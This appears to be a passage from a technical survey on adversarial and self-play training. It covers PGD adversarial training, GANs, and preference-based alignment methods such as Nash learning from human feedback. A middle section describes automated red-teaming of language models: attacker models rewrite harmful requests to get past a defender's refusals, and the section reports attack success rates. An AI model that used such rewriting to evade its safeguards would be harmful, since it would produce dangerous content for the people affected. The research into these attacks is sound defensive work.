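To lower M by gradient descent, the learner needs its slope. That looks difficult, because the best attack changes with θ. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin shows that the learner can usually ignore this change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its conditions:

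1. S is compact and not empty.
2. For every δ in S, L has a gradient with respect to θ.
3. That gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together.

The slope of M in a direction h is then the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, δ*) over all best responses δ*, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one best response, M has an ordinary gradient at θ, equal to ∇L(θ, δ*).

For example, suppose a program predicts a number θ, the adversary then picks the true value δ anywhere from −1 to 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². The adversary does best by picking the end of the range farther from θ, so the worst-case loss is M(θ) = (|θ| + 1)². At θ = 2, the best response is δ = −1. With δ held there, the slope of the loss is 2(2 + 1) = 6, which is also the slope of M. A gradient descent step with step size 0.1 moves θ to 1.4 and lowers M from 9 to 5.76.

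The learner can ignore how its parameters affect the attack because the adversary is already maximizing the loss that the learner is minimizing. If the best response lies in the interior of S, shifting it slightly has no first-order effect on that loss. In the example, the best response lies at the end of the range, and a small change in θ leaves it there. The bank that retrained its model, by contrast, went wrong because it ignored how the model affected its customers.

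The learner also has to take small steps. If it jumps to the best prediction for the latest attack, it goes from 2 to −1 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. M stays at 4, although it would be 1 at θ = 0. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses can also fail to converge for a simple linear classifier, even though that game has a unique Nash equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

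### When two attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the negative gradient at any best attack, if it isn't zero, points downhill on M. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues had shown that M rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference fails where two attacks tie for best, because M has a kink there and can rise in both directions.

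For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss near (0, 0) is 10 + 2x + y under one attack and 10 − x + y under the other. At (0, 0) both losses are 10, so either attack is a best response. A gradient step of size η against the first attack moves the parameters to (−2η, −η), which lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η. A step against the second attack raises the first loss by η. Either step therefore raises the worst-case loss, however small η is. Lowering y alone would reduce both losses.

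Exact ties are rare at randomly chosen parameters, but minimizing a maximum tends to lead towards them. In the prediction example, the minimum of M is at θ = 0, where the attacks −1 and 1 tie. M is still a fixed function, so these cases show only that the usual update doesn't always lower it. With Latorre and colleagues' corrected method, some networks gained robustness faster early in training. But the usual method worked better on networks with two very common components, a result they say current theory can't explain.

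### Image classifiers

An image classifier can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues proposed training classifiers on the worst such copies. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they let the adversary change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can compute the exact best response for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps uphill on the loss and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD finds attacks with close to the maximum loss, though they acknowledge that a few isolated,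 much stronger attacks could exist.

Training against PGD steadily lowered the loss on attacked images, even though Danskin's conditions don't strictly hold, because the networks contain units whose output isn't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack far from optimal can make the learner's update misleading, and notes that practitioners usually stop the search for an attack early. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), adversarial training remains one of the most reliable defences, with PGD as the de facto standard.

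Even an attack that exactly maximizes the loss may fail to cause a mistake when another attack would succeed. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give the right answer. Suppose one attack leaves a classifier giving 40% to the right category and 30% to each of two others, and another leaves it giving 45% to the right category and 55% to a wrong one. The first attack has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes a mistake. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore have the attacker aim for mistakes while the classifier still minimizes its loss. If the attacker plays its best response and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the classifier's loss is still a fixed function of its parameters. But the attacker no longer maximizes that loss, so Danskin's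 theorem doesn't give the function's gradient.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is expensive because every step needs another gradient. A cheaper attack takes a single large step, changing each colour value by the maximum amount in whichever direction the loss initially rises. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on a wide network. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Trained on | Original images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
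|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified images altered by those attacks better than the originals, yet it misclassified every image attacked with PGD. One-step training can work when the permitted changes are smaller, because the loss is then nearly linear over the permitted range and both attacks produce similar images.

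The one-step attack is a fixed rule, so the loss under it is a fixed function of the parameters. The attack depends only on the signs of the loss's slopes with respect to the input. While those signs stay the same, the usual update follows the slope of the one-step loss. When a sign flips, the loss can jump, and the update does not account for this. Training can reach a low one-step loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail to find harmful perturbations.

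In many runs the network becomes robust and then abruptly loses its robustness. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. In its tests, attack steps larger than 11/255 of the colour scale led to 0% accuracy under PGD. It recommends checking a batch of training images with PGD and stopping training when accuracy on the batch suddenly drops.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, Pan compared two versions 100 batches apart:

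| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 would mean the attacks point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, so the one-step attack had started to fail.

Pan also tested networks along the straight line from a running average of the parameters, which remained robust, to the collapsed parameters. Along this line, the one-step loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its initial value. The one-step loss is therefore nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, so its gradient does little to move the parameters back toward the robust ones.

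To prevent collapse, Pan resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. This worked in every run of a modified one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs on CIFAR-10. It failed with plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Even where the resets work, they rely on PGD, the stronger attack, to detect the problem.

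### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, the adversary is a discriminator that estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. In the original version, the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes

V = (average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images)

If an image x has probability p(x) among real images and q(x) among generated ones, the best response is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Substituting this into V gives

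V = 2 JS(p, q) − log 4

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they never overlap. With a best-responding discriminator, the generator therefore has a fixed objective.

An out-of-date discriminator can be very misleading. Suppose there are only two images, A and B, which are equally common in the data, and the generator produces A 80% of the time. The best discriminator gives A a probability of 0.38 of being real, and B 0.71. If it stays frozen while the generator changes, the losses are:

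| Generator's share of A | V with the frozen discriminator | V with the best discriminator | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.285 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| 50% | −1.515 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0% | −1.899 | −0.955 | 0.216 |

The generator's first step is in the right direction, but if the discriminator stays frozen, the generator overshoots the correct mixture and ends up producing only B. If the discriminator then catches up and is frozen again, the generator switches to A. A discriminator that learns alongside the generator lags less, but its feedback still depends on its own parameters, and therefore on the history of training.

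One remedy is to update the generator against the discriminator as it would be after several more training steps. Metz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, and their update also accounted for how the generator's parameters affect those steps. As the number of steps grows, the loss approaches the one with an optimal discriminator, provided that the discriminator's training converges to that optimum. They tested the method on data from eight clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary generator's samples moved from cluster to cluster without settling, while the samples from a generator trained with ten extra discriminator steps per update spread over all eight.

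A best-responding discriminator can also stop the generator from learning. If the distributions of real and generated images don't overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) between them is log 2 however close they are, so its gradient is zero. To avoid this, practitioners often change the generator's loss or use a discriminator whose score can change only gradually as the image changes.

### Rotation and missing equilibria

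Berard and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether the update field of real networks rotates around the points where training ends. They measured the field's angle to the straight line between the initial and final parameters, and computed the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so imaginary parts show that the field has a rotational component. They found substantial rotation on image data as well as on simple mixtures. The end points were often saddle points of the generator's own loss, so the generator could have lowered its loss by changing only its own parameters. Such points aren't local Nash equilibria, yet the networks produced good images.

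Farnia and Ozdaglar showed in *Do GANs Always Have Nash Equilibria?* (2020) that some GAN games have no equilibrium, not even a local one. To see how this can happen, suppose the data are −1 half the time and 1 half the time, and the generator can produce only one number, g. The discriminator gives every number a score, which may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. It is trained to maximize the average score of the data minus the score of g, and the generator is trained to minimize this difference.

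When the discriminator plays a best response, the gap equals the average distance from g to the data. This distance is 1 for any g between −1 and 1 and larger outside that range, so the generator's worst-case loss is a fixed function, minimized by any g in the range. But no pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because whenever the discriminator plays a best response, at least one of the two data points has a higher score than g, and the generator gains by moving there.

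Two objectives that coincide in rock-paper-scissors differ in this example. Minimizing the worst-case loss requires a best response only from the adversary, while a Nash equilibrium also requires that the learner can't gain by changing its strategy against a fixed adversary. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore proposed a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the discriminator can partly adjust to the generator's move.

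### One language model as attacker and defender

Developers of language models train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get past the training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version without seeing the original or the attacker's reasoning. Another model judges the result, and the attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

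They proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, according to the judge. In the simplified game of the proof, an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores 0:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
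3. By refusing everything, the defender would score at least 0.
4. The defender could therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The third step assumes that the defender can score 0 by refusing, but the reward used in training penalizes refusing harmless requests. An appendix treats the remaining reward terms as constraints and states that the theorem still applies. However, one of these constraints is not refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything defender used in the proof. The argument can be repaired if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, such as one that reliably tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

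The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one, as the appendix acknowledges. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Diverse attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but an attacker can produce them without being near equilibrium. The defender also became almost perfectly harmless against its own attacker, but this result, like a self-play score, doesn't measure how it would do against stronger opponents.

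Liu and colleagues report cutting attack success by up to 95%. This matches their result for Llama-3.1-8B on plainly worded harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On a set of disguised requests, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. By the theorem, a defender at equilibrium would not have answered any of these prompts harmfully, so training had not reached equilibrium.

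Attacks that adapt to the defender also still worked after training. An automated attacker that converses over several turns succeeded 62–80% of the time against three trained Qwen models, down from 76–88% before training. The training game did not include conversations of several turns, so a method that refines a single prompt is a fairer test. That method succeeded 11–19% of the time after training, about half as often as before.

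Training against a moving attacker still helped. For Qwen2.5-14B with no additional training on ordinary conversation, 27% of the disguised requests succeeded after self-play, compared with 51% after training on fixed attacks.

### Separate attackers and defenders

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues against using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is not a safe defender. It also argues against a zero-sum payoff, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Its method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. The attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or to avoid answering harmless ones, so it gets no reward for gibberish. The judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, and slowly moving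 averages of both models generate the training data.

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B as Paulus and colleagues measured them, with a different judge from Liu and colleagues:

| Defender | Fixed attacks, HarmBench | Fixed attacks, WildJailbreak | Adaptive single-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% |
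| AdvGame with GRPO and individual scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | Not reported |
| AdvGame without the moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | Not reported |

Removing the averages worsened results much more than holding the attacker's skill fixed, so the improvement did not come mainly from a stronger attacker. The averages don't always help, since the GRPO version got worse with them. With Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame also reduced compliance with harmless requests worded like attacks from 98.8% to 69.9%.

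Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique equilibrium if each model has a separate table entry for every input. Each player's reward includes a pull towards the original model, which gives that player a single best strategy. Paulus and colleagues also treat the defender's best answer to each prompt as independent of the attacker's strategy. If that were right, the defender would have a fixed target for every prompt, and the attacker would only determine which prompts the defender trained on.

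But their argument lets the best answer depend on the original request, which the real defender doesn't see. If an attacker turns a harmful and a harmless request into the same ambiguous prompt, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each request, and therefore on the attacker. Requiring rewrites to preserve the request's intent makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out. The results don't show that AdvGame reached an equilibrium either. In a test with ten attempts per request, its attacker still succeeded on 11.3% of requests against the defender it had trained with.

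A stronger attacker can also make learning harder. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, trained one model both to insert errors into partial solutions and to recover from them. At first the model almost never recovered, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the model to imitate repairs it had written with the correct steps in view.

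## Whether cyclic human preferences leave a target to train towards

AdvGame's judge compared answers in pairs, and so do people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, to these choices, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This training has a fixed objective once the scores are fixed. But the scores can represent people's choices only if those choices put the answers in a consistent order.

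### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle.

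A group can have cyclic preferences even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of the population ranks the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. But consistent people alone can't produce the rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so among consistent people the three rates add up to at most 200%. These add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the people must have cyclic preferences of their own, perhaps because they judge one pair by accuracy and another by clarity.

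Reward models usually assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, as in Elo ratings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a free score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. If developers collect all three comparisons equally often, the Borda scores are 0.40 for A and 0.55 for both B and C. The fitted model then misses every preference rate by 20 percentage points:

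| Preference | People | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 80% | 60% |

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compared. In this example, A comes first if nobody compares C with A, B comes first if nobody compares A with B, and C comes first if nobody compares B with C. The language model still has a fixed objective, but that objective depends on how developers collected the data.

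### A lottery that no answer beats

Now suppose the language model answers at random, giving A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, people prefer this lottery at the rate

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5

where a comparison of A with itself counts as a half. The same sum gives 0.5 against B and against C. No answer beats the lottery, and therefore no mixture of answers does either.

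In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues introduced the term von Neumann winner for a lottery over answers whose pick people prefer to any given alternative at least half the time. Voting theorists already knew it as a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) notes that this lottery is the Nash equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game. Each player names an answer and receives the share of people who prefer it to the other player's answer, minus 1/2.

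Such a lottery therefore always exists, and its exploitability is zero. Always giving B has an exploitability of 0.1, because 60% of people prefer A, while always giving C has 0.2 and always giving A has 0.3. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that populations with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare, so the target is almost always unique.

If one answer beats every other, it is called the Condorcet winner, and the lottery always chooses it. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium uses a single answer only when there is a Condorcet winner. They also give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth is preferred to each of them 51% to 53% of the time. The target is then the fourth answer, even though no reward score can agree with all of those majorities.

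### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in 2023. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Two policies then play a game in which policy π receives

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref)

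Here P(π ≻ π′) is the average rate at which people prefer π's answers to those of its opponent π′, and the KL terms penalize each policy for leaving a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. For any positive τ, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition that defines it:

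π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is a regularized equilibrium like those of magnetic mirror descent. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy gives A 24% of the time, B 48% and C 28%. People would prefer B to this mixture 53% of the time.

To reach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues' algorithm has the policy play against a blend m of itself and the reference model:

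m(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · e^(η P(y ≻ m))

where η is the step size. Answers that people prefer to the blend become more likely, so their rate against it works as a reward. This reward moves as the policy changes. The table shows each answer's rate against several opponents, without the penalty:

| Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
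| Always B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The lottery (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A policy that always switched to the highest reward would go from A to C to B and back to A, although people's preferences never changed. The equilibrium doesn't move either, because the preference model, the reference model and τ determine it completely.

By the standard of the equilibrium view, cyclic preferences do leave a target, because the end state of these penalized games must meet a fixed condition. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the distance from that condition with a fixed function, the penalized counterpart of exploitability. They also write that the games "do not admit a single objective to be maximized", which is true of the reward at each step.

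Training may still not find the target, because the learner gets comparisons only for answers it generates. Nan and colleagues constructed a case in which the number of samples a popular iterative method needs grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. By their formula, when the penalty's weight is 0.01, a run with fewer than about 1.8 billion samples fails at least 90% of the time. To fix this, they train a separate policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game.

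### Self-play and sequential versions

Because the game is symmetric, a single policy can play both sides. In 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues used this to drop the blended opponent. Their method samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each by how often it beats the others. As in fictitious play, the latest policy can keep cycling, but the average of the policies approaches the von Neumann winner if the learner's regret stays low. Later methods keep the self-play but change how the policy learns from it. One fits the policy to measured win rates. Another uses a squared loss on pairs of answers, which avoids estimating each answer's win rate.

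*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to image generators. Its update has the same form as magnetic mirror descent and uses an image's win rate against the previous policy as that image's value. On two versions of Stable Diffusion, the method outperformed methods that assume a reward score. Nan and colleagues likewise report that their method beat both reward-based and Nash baselines with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same amount of compute.

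Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it before giving its own. Without penalties, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the Follower responds to the actual answer. In the example the Leader gives B, because B loses to its strongest rival by a smaller margin than A or C does. The Follower replies to B with A, to A with C and to C with B. A user who keeps asking for another answer therefore sees all three in three attempts, whereas independent draws from the lottery would often repeat one.

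In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently outperformed the reward-based and Nash baselines, and the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower has the advantage of reading a draft first. It also improved the answers of other models without further training, so it had learned more than how to correct its own Leader.

None of these results shows that handling cycles caused the improvement. The methods also differ in where their training answers come from, how they explore and what loss they use, and any of these could affect the results even if preferences had no cycles.

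### How often preferences are cyclic

Theoretical estimates depend heavily on assumptions about people. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. They also proved that if at least three people rank the answers independently and no answer is too strongly favoured, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But this includes cases where the only cycle is among poor answers, which would not affect the target. Their result on Condorcet winners is more relevant. With three people, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so with 100 times as many answers it is about a tenth as high. Real people agree about many answers for reasons that these random models leave out.

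In a setting closer to practice, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) built tables of preferences among four answers and kept 4,924 transitive tables and 118 cyclic ones (2.3% of the total). It randomly selected which attributes of the answers to compare, so the percentage depends partly on that procedure. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) deliberately constructed cycles by choosing answers that each beat another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Its data can be used to test whether a model can learn cycles, but not whether cycles are common.

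Cycles have been counted more directly in AI judges, which often replace people in this kind of training. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so a document can easily have at least one cycle, and the median rate of cycles was zero for every judge. The worst document had cycles in 30% of its groups. Cycles were most common where the summaries differed only slightly in quality.

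These cycles may be more than noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a language model's repeated choices fit a mixture of several consistent orderings, which together can produce a cycle, as the rankings of three groups of voters can. But cycles in an AI judge's choices are weak evidence about people. None of these studies measures how often human majorities form cycles over language-model answers. If such cycles are rare among the best answers, the von Neumann winner is usually a single answer.

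### Who is asked and which answers they compare

The equilibrium is fixed for a given table of preferences, but developers influence the table. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that the equilibrium lottery can change with the mix of people even when the majority preference between each pair of options stays the same.

The Condorcet paradox with unequal groups illustrates this. For groups smaller than half the population, each answer's probability works out as 1 minus twice the share of the group that ranks it second:

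| Share ranking A, B, C | Share ranking B, C, A | Share ranking C, A, B | Lottery over A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| 45% | 20% | 35% | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| 51% | 29% | 20% | 1, 0, 0 |

In the first row, B is the favourite of 35% of people but appears only 10% of the time, while C is the favourite of 20% and appears 30% of the time. In the last row, the largest group makes up 51% of people, and the other groups no longer influence the answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore proposes a different target, which represents groups in proportion to their size.

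The maximal lottery also depends on which answers are available. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a case in which two thirds of voters prefer one answer to another, so the lottery gives the loser probability 0. Adding a third answer that completes a cycle raises that probability to 1/3. This seems to contradict *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which says that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two papers are compatible if the property concerns the comparison of two given lotteries. Adding an answer that neither lottery contains doesn't change how the two compare, but it does change which lottery is unbeaten in this case.

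Defenders of the lottery can reply that reward training's dependence on the set of answers is worse. Suppose the three answers from the 60%, 70% and 80% example are equally likely to appear in a comparison, and the language model also produces a copy of one of them. A copy of C gives B the highest Borda score, while a copy of A gives C the highest. The lottery only divides an answer's probability between its copies. Halpern and colleagues note that this protection covers only exact copies. If 50.1% of people prefer a paraphrase to the original and both do equally well against everything else, the paraphrase takes all of the original's probability.

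### Which voting properties survive

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency means that a lottery that is best for each of two groups is also best for the groups combined. Composition consistency means that a set of similar answers can be treated as a unit, so choices within it don't affect the rest. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) derives a similar result from population consistency, the protection against copies and a weak requirement to respect Condorcet winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for the lottery as a training target based on properties like these, and adds that the lottery needs only the pairwise comparisons that developers already collect.

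Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much depends on using the preference rate itself as the payoff. They replaced it with a function Ψ of the rate and found that the equilibrium always chooses a Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2

If Ψ is continuous and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) also equals 2Ψ(1/2), the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. An imperfect preference model therefore still leads to a Condorcet winner if it correctly predicts which answer the majority prefers in every pair.

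Because of that robustness, these properties don't determine the target within a cycle. In the example, the preference rates give (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), while their log-odds, which satisfy the same conditions, give (0.32, 0.53, 0.15). A function that rises steeply enough at 1/2 to treat almost every majority the same gives nearly a third each. A designer has to choose among these functions on other grounds.

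The penalty for leaving the reference model changes the properties again. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the unpenalized equilibrium always gives A. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the equilibrium gives A only 73% of the time, so it no longer fully respects a Condorcet winner. But *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that the penalty improves the von Neumann winner's properties overall, while the Borda rule still fails important ones. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), Korkmaz showed that the penalized equilibrium keeps population consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that people can gain only a little by misreporting their preferences.

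### Randomness and minorities

If a model chooses its answers by lottery, a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers. Pásztor and colleagues point out that this is undesirable where consistency matters. The main reply, from Halpern and colleagues, is that any single answer has to break the cycle somewhere, while a lottery reflects the disagreement. Liu and colleagues see the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences without adding anything to the objective.

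The unpenalized policy mixes answers only when the most preferred answers form a cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, it never gives B. Shi and colleagues considered a policy that instead gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and proved that in general no smooth function of the preference rates makes such a proportional policy the unique equilibrium. Developers who want proportional answers therefore need a different kind of method or a penalty, and a penalty makes the result depend on the reference model.

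### Strength of preference

A vote records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins and the lottery always chooses it. The average value of A is 0.31, compared with 0.75 for B.

With only two answers, reward training makes the same choice, so the fault lies in the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studied how much average value each method can lose as a result. Suppose value runs from 0 to 1, and let η measure how sharply people's choices respond to differences in it. When η is large, the best policy's average value can be up to about η/2 times the Nash policy's, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller factor. For reward training, the worst-case factor is at least about η. If η is 20, these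 factors are about 10 for the Nash policy and at least about 20 for reward training, so even the Nash policy can lose about nine tenths of the possible value.

Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal enough about the different types of people to optimize other measures of welfare. Developers could then choose their objective, which no method allows with only one comparison per person.

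### Uncertain preferences

Developers can only estimate the true preference rates. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy a fragile consensus if it relies on majorities too slim to distinguish from noise. For example, suppose surveys find that 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. The von Neumann winner is A, but if the true rates for A are 49%, it is B. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two cases. Reward training ranks B first in both, so it is the more stable method here, even though there is no cycle.

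Ahmed and colleagues let the opponent choose both its own policy and the preference table, as long as the table stays within a set distance of the estimated one. The trained policy then maximizes its worst-case result. This result is a fixed function of the policy, though it depends on the distance the designer allows. On their small test games, this method had a better worst-case result than Munos and colleagues' algorithm for every prompt. In summarization, outside AI judges preferred the policy trained this way in five of six setups.

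Horwitz and colleagues address a different weakness, this one in the average win rate. An answer that half of people love and half hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable, and a policy with a good average can fail badly on some prompts. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. With the penalty and moderate caution, the game still has a unique equilibrium that self-play can find. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant drop in overall win rate. The more cautious policy has its own fixed target, but people's preferences alone don't determine how cautious it should be.

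## Whether an objective that is changed on purpose is still one objective

In self-play and adversarial training, the loss changes as a by-product of learning. Designers can also change it deliberately, as when they phase out the simulated robot's reward for staying upright. There are three ways to describe what such a run pursues:

- **The final objective.** Training aims at what the last stage rewards, and the earlier stages are only aids.
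- **The whole schedule.** The objective is the sequence of losses, each for its own stretch of training.
- **The designer's goal.** The run has no single objective of its own. Its designers have one, and they use the changing losses to reach it.

### Bonuses that shrink

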